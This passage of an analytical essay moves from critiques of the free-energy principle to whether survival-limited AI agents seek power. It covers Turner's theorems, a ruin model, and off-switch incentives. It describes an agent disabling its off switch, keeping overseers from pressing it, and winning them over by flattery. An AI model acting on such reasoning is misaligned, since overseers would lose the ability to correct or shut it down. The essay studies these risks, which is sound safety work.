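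By 2021 Friston and two colleagues were claiming only that the inference appears on average. Aguilera and colleagues compare this with saying that the organisms in a population act, on average, to maximise their fitness. That may be true, but it is little help in predicting what a particular animal will do next, because that depends on the animal's own history.

History is also the main issue for Ezequiel Di Paolo, whose definition of adaptive systems was mentioned in the discussion of Ashby's homeostat, and for Evan Thompson and Randall Beer. In *Laying down a forking path*, they argue that the principle is incompatible with enactivism, the view that an organism's world becomes meaningful through its history of interactions with it. A gradient that averages over many possible histories leaves out the organism's particular history. Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues raise a more philosophical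 objection in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term "Markov blanket" in his work on networks of variables, and they question the step from a blanket in such a network to a real boundary in nature.

### Paths instead of states

Friston's side has conceded part of this criticism. In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) acknowledge the ambiguity about average motion but say that Aguilera and colleagues misread how surprisal and free energy are related. In a separate reply, *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, Sakthivadivel (2022) calls Aguilera and colleagues' derivations largely correct on two points and accepts that the state-based version of the principle is inappropriate for certain simple systems. He conjectures that a path-based version would still work.

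*The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) develops such a version, which assigns probabilities to the system's whole paths over time, given its starting state. The shock to the membrane is then not a problem, because the membrane's path includes it. If the inside and outside influence each other only through the blanket, their paths are independent given the blanket's path, and the proof doesn't need a steady state. A child's most probable path can be to grow, without returning to an earlier state.

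This is an improvement, but it makes the principle even more general. The most probable path is the one the system would take without noise, so saying that a child follows it just means that the child follows its own dynamics. To predict anything, a researcher needs a specific model of those dynamics. Friston and colleagues agree, and compare the principle to Hamilton's principle of least action in physics. That principle can't be false, and no one can learn to throw a ball from it, but it can be used to simulate the throw. In their account, the falsifiable claims come from the particular model.

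The 2022 paper also defines the guess to be the true conditional probability, which makes the error D zero from the start. This avoids the gap in the 2013 proof, but it departs from ordinary variational inference, a statistical method in which the data are fixed and a program lowers the free energy by improving its guess. In the steady-state version of the principle, the guess is perfect by definition, so only the surprisal changes. Friston and colleagues notice the difference and ask whether talk of inference is "just teleological window-dressing". They answer that the most probable path of the internal and active states is also the path of a Bayesian filter, the kind of algorithm engineers use to track a moving object from noisy measurements. Their demonstration assumes smooth noise and uses a linear approximation, which for most systems is accurate only over short times.

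Theorists are still extending the principle. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) proposes a bridge between it and integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness.

### What this explains about purpose

The derivation works equally well with the labels "inside" and "outside" exchanged, as Friston and colleagues remark, so if a cell is inferring the state of the pond, the pond is also inferring the state of the cell. People don't usually think that a pond has goals concerning the cells in it, so the mathematics must leave out whatever makes the cell different. That could be the cell's need to keep producing itself, which Di Paolo emphasised, or the range of things it could do but doesn't. Friston suggested in 2013 that living things might be the ones whose blankets have the least entropy, but immediately added that this can't be the whole story, because a petrified stone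 also has low entropy.

The free-energy principle helps explain how a simple cell could respond to conditions it has no direct contact with. If a thing lasts and interacts with its surroundings only across a boundary, its inside should often be correlated with what is outside. But the principle assumes that the thing lasts, so it can't also explain why it lasts. In 2013 Friston described the resulting homeostasis as "as illusory as the free energy minimization upon which it rests".

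Treating typical states as goals also goes wrong in medicine. Suppose somebody's systolic blood pressure has been around 170 for thirty years. That reading is now the least surprising one for this person, and a drug that lowered it to 125 would produce a very surprising one. A defender of this view could use the probability density for healthy people instead. That gives the right answer, but a doctor has then supplied the norm from outside, just as somebody chose the minimum stock for the fishery.

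In many active-inference models, the researcher instead writes down a density over preferred states and builds an agent that minimises free energy relative to it. Biehl and colleagues' objections don't apply to such agents, since nobody claims to have derived the agents' goals from their existence. The density works much like a reward. With the bell curve for body temperature, the surprisal is twice the squared distance from 37 °C plus a constant. Keramati and Gutkin's drive for a single need, with the exponents 4 and 2, is also the squared distance from a setpoint.

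A modeller can also specify limits instead of a setpoint. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) gives artificial agents internal variables, such as energy and heat, and penalizes deviations from a viable range. When these variables get worse, the agent either becomes more cautious or explores more, depending on the design. If there is no penalty anywhere within the range, the agent has no reason to prefer the middle and is free to pursue something else while it stays inside.

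## An agent that only has to survive: does it still seek power?

Many AI researchers fear an agent whose goal is to keep the conditions of its own survival within a viable range, even though this goal seems more modest than maximising a score. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a self-preserving AI could be especially dangerous, and that people might give an AI this goal on purpose, perhaps because they want to interact with something more human-like.

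### Why almost any goal seems to reward survival

In 2008 the American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that almost any efficient goal-directed system would have the same few drives. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) lists four: to become more efficient, to protect the goal from changes, to gain resources, and to avoid shutdown. Nobody has to program these drives, because a disabled system stops making progress towards nearly any objective. Omohundro's example was a chess-playing robot that resists being turned off, breaks into other machines to copy itself, and takes resources without regard for anyone's safety.

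In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this the instrumental convergence thesis. He also claimed that intelligence and final goals are largely independent, so a very capable agent could want almost anything. If both claims hold, agents with quite different goals would still compete with people for the same means. Instrumental pressure is the tendency of a goal to reward an agent for gaining resources or control, or for protecting itself.

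For an agent that only has to survive, self-protection is the goal itself. It is less obvious that such an agent has reason to gather resources or control people.

### Counting reward functions

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned part of Omohundro's argument into theorems. They study Markov decision processes with finitely many states, in which the agent sees the whole state and acts optimally. They take any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards to the states. An action "tends to be optimal" if at least as many of these reassignments favour it as favour the alternative.

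Suppose a robot will end up permanently off, in its dock, or in the garden. There are six ways to assign rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to these three states. Being off is best in two of the six, so staying on is best in the other four. The theorem requires the options available after staying on to include a relabelled copy of those available after shutdown. This condition is easy to satisfy because shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can't leave. The result about avoiding shutdown also assumes that the agent maximises its average reward over unlimited time.

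Turner and colleagues measure the power of a state by the best score available from it, averaged over many reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the state in which the agent is switched off scores 1/2 on average. A state that offers a choice of two final states scores 2/3, and one that offers three scores 3/4. Moving to a state with more power isn't always optimal. In one of their examples, going north leads to a state from which the agent can reach all three final states, while going north-east leaves only two within reach. North offers more power, but north-east is optimal two times in three, because going north first is usually a detour.

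They conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they prove nothing about resources. They also acknowledge that they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers other agents.

### The same count for a satisficer

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that these theorems extend to an agent that satisfices rather than looking for the best outcome. In its Pac-Man example, the player can die to a ghost, eat an apple or eat a cherry. The three outcomes again have values of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. The satisficer picks at random among the outcomes worth at least 3.

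In two of the six orders death is worth 0, and the satisficer always survives. In the other four, death and one fruit are both good enough, and it survives half the time. By Turner and Tadepalli's own numbers for the satisficer, survival is strictly favoured in one third of the orders and tied with death in the rest, although they write in their caption that it is strictly favoured in two thirds. The theorem still holds, because no order favours death.

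Averaged over the six orders, the satisficer, a maximiser and an agent that picks at random all survive two times in three, because two of the three outcomes involve survival. Turner and Tadepalli also prove that this tendency grows with the ratio of survival outcomes to death outcomes. If survival leads to 500 times as many outcomes as death, at least 500 times as many reassignments favour survival as favour death.

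The result therefore depends on how we count outcomes. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can wander through but never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most agents tend to enter it. Either adding Dreamland is an easy way to make agents safe, or a sensible agent would treat all of it as one state, in which case the number of states was never a good guide to what agents will do. Thorstad is sympathetic to the second answer.

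A viability kernel does not have this weakness, because splitting the "off" state into a thousand copies changes neither the constraint set nor the states from which an agent can remain within that set. The weakness returns only if the agent picks at random among the permitted outcomes, as Turner and Tadepalli's satisficer does.

### A reserve against ruin

An agent lives on a reserve. At each step it gains one unit with probability 0.6 or loses one with probability 0.4, and it dies when the reserve reaches zero. Let r be the chance that the reserve ever falls one unit below its present level. Either the agent loses a unit now, or it gains one and later falls two units:

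r = 0.4 + 0.6r²

The solutions are 1 and 2/3, and 2/3 is the correct one because gains are more likely than losses. An agent with n units has to fall one unit n times to die, so its chance of eventual ruin is (2/3)ⁿ.

| Reserve | Chance of eventual ruin | Reduction from one more unit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13% | 4.4 percentage points |
| 10 | 1.7% | 0.6 points |
| 20 | 0.03% | 0.01 points |

Each further unit removes a third of the remaining risk, but the risk never reaches zero. An agent that maximises its chance of survival therefore always seeks more units, even though survival sounds like a bounded goal.

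An agent that only needs a 99% chance of surviving can stop building its reserve at 12 units. But if the chance must stay at least 99% at every later moment, no reserve is permanently enough, because losses can take any reserve below 12.

The pressure disappears if runs of losses are limited in length and the agent can recover fully between them. Suppose the agent never loses more than three times in a row, and at least three gains follow each run of losses before the next one starts. An agent with 4 units then never falls below 1 and is back to at least 4 before the next run, so a fifth unit adds nothing. Limiting the length of the runs is not enough, because repeated cycles of three losses and one gain would exhaust any reserve.

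The agent also has to be certain of the bound. If it thinks there is a small chance that runs of six are possible, and it maximises its probability of survival, it will want 7 units. Doubt about the model therefore has the same effect as unbounded noise.

### Stronger heaters and locked windows

Two facts about viability theory may seem to favor seeking power. Adding controls never shrinks a viability kernel, because every evolution that was possible before remains possible. Taking options away from an opponent never shrinks a discriminating kernel, because a controller that could cope with all the opponent's moves can cope with the moves that remain.

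In both cases the kernel may stay the same. When it is 0 °C outside, the house's kernel is already the whole band, so a heater of 10 °C per hour instead of 3 would not enlarge it. But on the night of −15 °C, when the first heater could not keep up, a heater of 4 °C per hour would have made the whole band viable.

The opponent can be an occupant who opens windows. Suppose it is 0 °C outside and an open window cools the house by up to 1 °C per hour. At 18 °C the house loses at most 2.8 °C per hour and the heater can supply 3, so the heating agent can ignore the window. If an open window cools the house by up to 2 °C per hour, the loss at 18 °C can reach 3.8, which is more than the heater can supply. An agent that has to stay in the band whatever the occupant does must then lock the window before the temperature falls to 18 °C.

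So a limit creates instrumental pressure only when the agent cannot otherwise meet it, whereas each extra unit of the reserve always helped a little. The pressure can appear abruptly. With a draught of 1 °C per hour, the agent has no reason to interfere with the occupant, but at 2 °C per hour it cannot stay within its limits any other way.

Outside the viability kernel, the agent cannot stay within its limits forever, so its goal no longer favours one action over another. If it follows Aubin's advice and stays within its limits for as long as possible, it is maximising again, and any resource that would give it another hour is worth having.

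### Is "off" within the limits?

Suppose the limits require the agent to be running, and a person can press an off switch at any moment. Pressing it is a disturbance the agent can't counter, so no state with a working switch is in the discriminating kernel. The agent is guaranteed to stay within its limits only once it has disabled the switch or made sure that nobody can reach it. A maximiser would weigh the risk of shutdown against the trouble of interfering, but this agent has no score to trade against that risk. In this case, giving an agent limits is therefore more dangerous than giving it a score to maximise.

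If being off is an acceptable state, the problem disappears, because switching the agent off doesn't push it outside its limits. But the agent can then always succeed by switching itself off, just as the car in front of the wall can meet its limit forever by parking. A useful agent therefore needs something else to do.

Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that if an agent's goal takes time to achieve and people may cancel it, the chance of cancellation lowers the expected result, whatever the goal is. If a goal takes 20 years and there is a 1% chance each year that people will end the project, the agent has an 82% chance of finishing. Safely removing people's ability to cancel would raise that chance by up to 18 percentage points. Clark concedes that the argument shows only the direction of the incentive, not its size, so it doesn't predict what an agent will do.

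The argument doesn't apply to an agent that thinks an override might correct its mistakes, or to an agent with incomplete preferences, which the philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed as a way to make agents accept shutdown. It also doesn't apply if the agent's limits count being off as acceptable, since shutdown then doesn't stop the agent from meeting its goal.

Designers might want the agent to obey the switch, which requires more than indifference to it. They could exclude every state in which the agent is still running a minute after someone presses the switch. The agent must then shut down after a press, but it is free to keep people from pressing the switch. Clark's main worry is this kind of veto management, in which the override exists but nobody ever uses it.

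Clark argues that concern for human welfare might not prevent it. An agent that adds up everyone's welfare counts harm to its overseers only in proportion to their number. Suppose 80 of 8 billion people are overseers and hold a hundred-millionth of the total welfare. Ruining all their lives would then reduce expected welfare by less than a one-in-a-million chance of cancellation would. Clark deliberately leaves out such arithmetic because the ranges for the numbers are the least defended part of the argument. A minimum level of welfare for each person would avoid this problem, because gains for other people can't make up for pushing someone below it. The agent could still win over its overseers by flattery.

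### The agent or the world, and for how long

A limit on an agent's own conduct is usually easy to keep. A fishing boat that must not take more than 100 tonnes can stay in port, and its owner has no reason to stop other boats. But if an agent has to keep the fish stock above a floor, and other boats could take enough fish to push the stock below it, the agent has to control those boats.

The heating agent also has to stay on, even if the limit doesn't mention the agent. Without it, the house cools below 18 °C in winter, so shutting it down breaks the limit unless someone else takes over the heater. Counting "off" as an acceptable state for the agent therefore doesn't remove the need to stay on when other limits concern the world. Designers could make the limit apply only while the agent is running, but then the agent could end its responsibility for a cold house by shutting down.

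A deadline helps in both cases. Starting from 5 units, the agent with the reserve has a 13% chance of eventual ruin, but only a 3.4% chance of dying within ten steps. With 11 units it can't die in that time, since it loses at most one unit per step. So an agent that maximises its chance of surviving ten steps has no use for a twelfth unit. Over 1,000 steps it would need 1,001 units to be equally safe, so a long deadline restrains the agent much less than a short one.

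Designers could instead cap the reserve, so that any gain beyond the cap is lost. Whatever the cap, the agent is certain to die eventually if runs of losses can be any length, because a long enough run is bound to come. But an agent that starts with a full reserve survives about 50,000 steps on average with a cap of 20 units, and about 2.9 million with a cap of 30. For any deadline, designers can choose a cap that makes death before then unlikely enough.

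### Permission is not prohibition

An agent deep inside its kernel has no need to seize power, but its limits don't prevent it from doing so. Locking the window when the draught is mild keeps the house in the band, so the regulation map includes that action. The agent's behaviour depends on how it chooses among permitted actions. If it picks an acceptable outcome at random, and 98 of the 99 acceptable outcomes involve locked windows, it locks the windows with probability 98/99. If it maximises some other reward within its limits, it again has a reason to acquire any resource that raises that reward.

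Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give a formal reason to worry about such choices. They study objectives that depend only on outcomes, and call performance catastrophic when it falls well below what an agent acting without any information would achieve. They prove a lower bound on how much a designer has to specify to avoid this:

information needed ≥ D / p

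D grows with the number of bits it takes to pick out one safe outcome. p is the probability that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome, averaged over possible environments, for the outcome where this probability is highest. If D is 1,000 bits and p is one in a million, the designer has to supply a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. Marklund and colleagues think the real numbers would be far larger. For a coding agent, describing one outcome might take terabytes, and a safe objective would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

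The bound assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. They relax this only partly, by letting the agent generalise perfectly within known groups of outcomes and not at all between them. Human preferences are more regular than that, so the true requirement is probably smaller.

The theorem also applies to goals that only set limits. "Stay running" and "keep the house between 18 and 22 °C" take few bits to state and leave an enormous number of outcomes tied for best. In the model of Marklund and colleagues, the agent breaks ties with a fixed list unrelated to what the designer wants. Most outcomes in the model are bad, so a very capable agent with a simple limit would probably pick a bad one.

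They propose limiting how hard the agent optimises. The agent starts from a distribution of simple behaviour and is penalised for moving away from it. The rule that best balances expected score against this penalty multiplies each policy's starting probability by e^(λ × its expected score), where λ is the optimisation pressure, and then rescales the results. They prove that with the right λ, such an agent can do better than one acting without information, however few bits the designer provides.

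With a limit, every policy that is certain to stay within it has the same score, so the rule does not change their relative frequencies. Suppose the starting distribution is ordinary human behaviour, where half the policies keep the house in the band quietly and one in a million does it by taking over the neighbourhood's power supply. However strong the pressure, the chance of a takeover is then at most about two in a million. If only one policy in a million kept the house in the band quietly, the chance could reach one half. Like a quantilizer, this method is reassuring only when ordinary behaviour can readily meet the limit.

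Heavy selection, Aubin's rule that a system changes its controls only when viability is at stake, needs no starting distribution. An agent following this rule in a house that is holding its temperature has no reason to lock windows or buy a bigger heater. But an agent already buying one new server a day would keep buying them until some limit stopped it, so a designer has to start it from a harmless routine. The agent also does nothing to prepare before it reaches the edge of its viability kernel. If only a drastic control is left there, it has to use it, whereas an agent that prepared earlier might have needed only an extra blanket.

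Designers can limit the agent's power more directly by excluding states in which it controls more than a certain amount of money, computing power or access. If the kernel is then empty, they learn before switching the agent on that it can't meet its other limits without exceeding the cap.

### Doubts about convergence

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow doubts that agents with different goals would tend to seek power. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are random. For any two actions with different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour each. Gallow concludes that we should put no better than even odds on Sia choosing to protect her survival, improve her mind or acquire resources. An agent that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to stop and gather resources first.

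Gallow does find weaker biases towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. The first and third conflict for plans to seek power, because there are more such plans but they leave more to chance. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft on the same question, Gallow admits to having no idea which bias is stronger in a particular decision. One reply is that the first part of the analysis doesn't test Omohundro and Bostrom's claim, because its one-off decisions have no later stage at which resources could be useful.

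None of this is reassuring about an agent that only has to survive, because its desires aren't random. Clark answers Gallow in a similar way. He derives how much an override would set the agent back from what its goal requires, without assuming any distribution of goals.

Gallow's paper also makes a point that does apply here, which is that something can be valuable to have without being worth pursuing, as a billion dollars is for most people. Suppose the agent with the reserve gets one chance to take a unit by force, and the attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent. With 14 units, the attempt is worth the risk because it cuts the total chance of ruin from 0.34% to 0.33%. With 15 units, it raises the chance from 0.23% to 0.25%, so even an agent that wants only to survive should decline. Such an agent would keep seeking more units without limit only if getting them carried no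 risk.

Thorstad adds that agents usually have several goals. Money would help with most of them, but most people don't rob banks, because they also care about other people and the law. This argument gives no reassurance about an agent whose only goal is survival. It applies more strongly to an agent with survival as one limit among several, because a limit against robbery rules out robbing a bank however much the money would help. Thorstad also notes that wanting some power is very different from wanting enough to disempower humanity, and that the theorems do not show that the first leads to the second.

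Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. On one candidate account, an action promotes a goal if it makes achieving the goal more probable. Extra power then does not promote survival for an agent that is already certain to survive, such as the one with 4 units and bounded losses. Every extra unit does promote survival if the agent faces unbounded losses.

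It is also disputed whether an agent must protect its own goals to be rational. The philosophy paper *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require this, because changing a goal is not a failure to take the means to it. If that is right, people could widen an agent's limits to include being switched off, and rationality would not require the agent to resist. But the argument does not guarantee that a trained agent would accept the change.

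### What language models do

These arguments describe agents with one fixed goal. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) questions whether scenarios built on a single overriding goal fit current language models, because these models generate answers partly at random from plausible continuations, guided by the whole conversation so far.

Thorstad offers an anecdote on the same side. Asked to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, GPT-4o refused to give everyone tumours to speed up its research. A model's description of what it would do is weak evidence of how it would act as an agent with real tools, and GPT-4o, released in 2024, is well behind the models that companies now deploy as agents.

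Turner and Tadepalli predict that the tendency to seek power should appear as training methods improve. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an older learning algorithm called DQN never found its way out of the first room, so no choice of reward could make it leave. Algorithms that explore better can learn to leave, and leaving is optimal for most rewards. By this reasoning, good behaviour in weak agents is little evidence that stronger ones will behave well.

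*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier tests of self-preservation in language models as single, often qualitative observations, and proposes looking for logical inconsistencies in a model's decisions instead. For example, a model might recommend replacing an outdated program with a better one, except when the outdated program is the model itself. This is a better test than asking a model whether it wants to survive, because a model can learn the right answer from its training text.

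Even a clear bias of this kind wouldn't show what sort of goal causes it. A model that resists replacement might be protecting its own operation, or it might be trying to finish a task that it can't finish once replaced. To tell these apart, a test has to vary what the model needs. A model that is protecting a task should stop resisting when its successor will complete the task, while one with a limit that requires it to keep running should resist anyway. An experiment could also vary the model's reserve of resources. If the model gathers resources only until it is safe, it is behaving as if it had a limit. If it keeps gathering them after its survival is guaranteed, it is pursuing something else.
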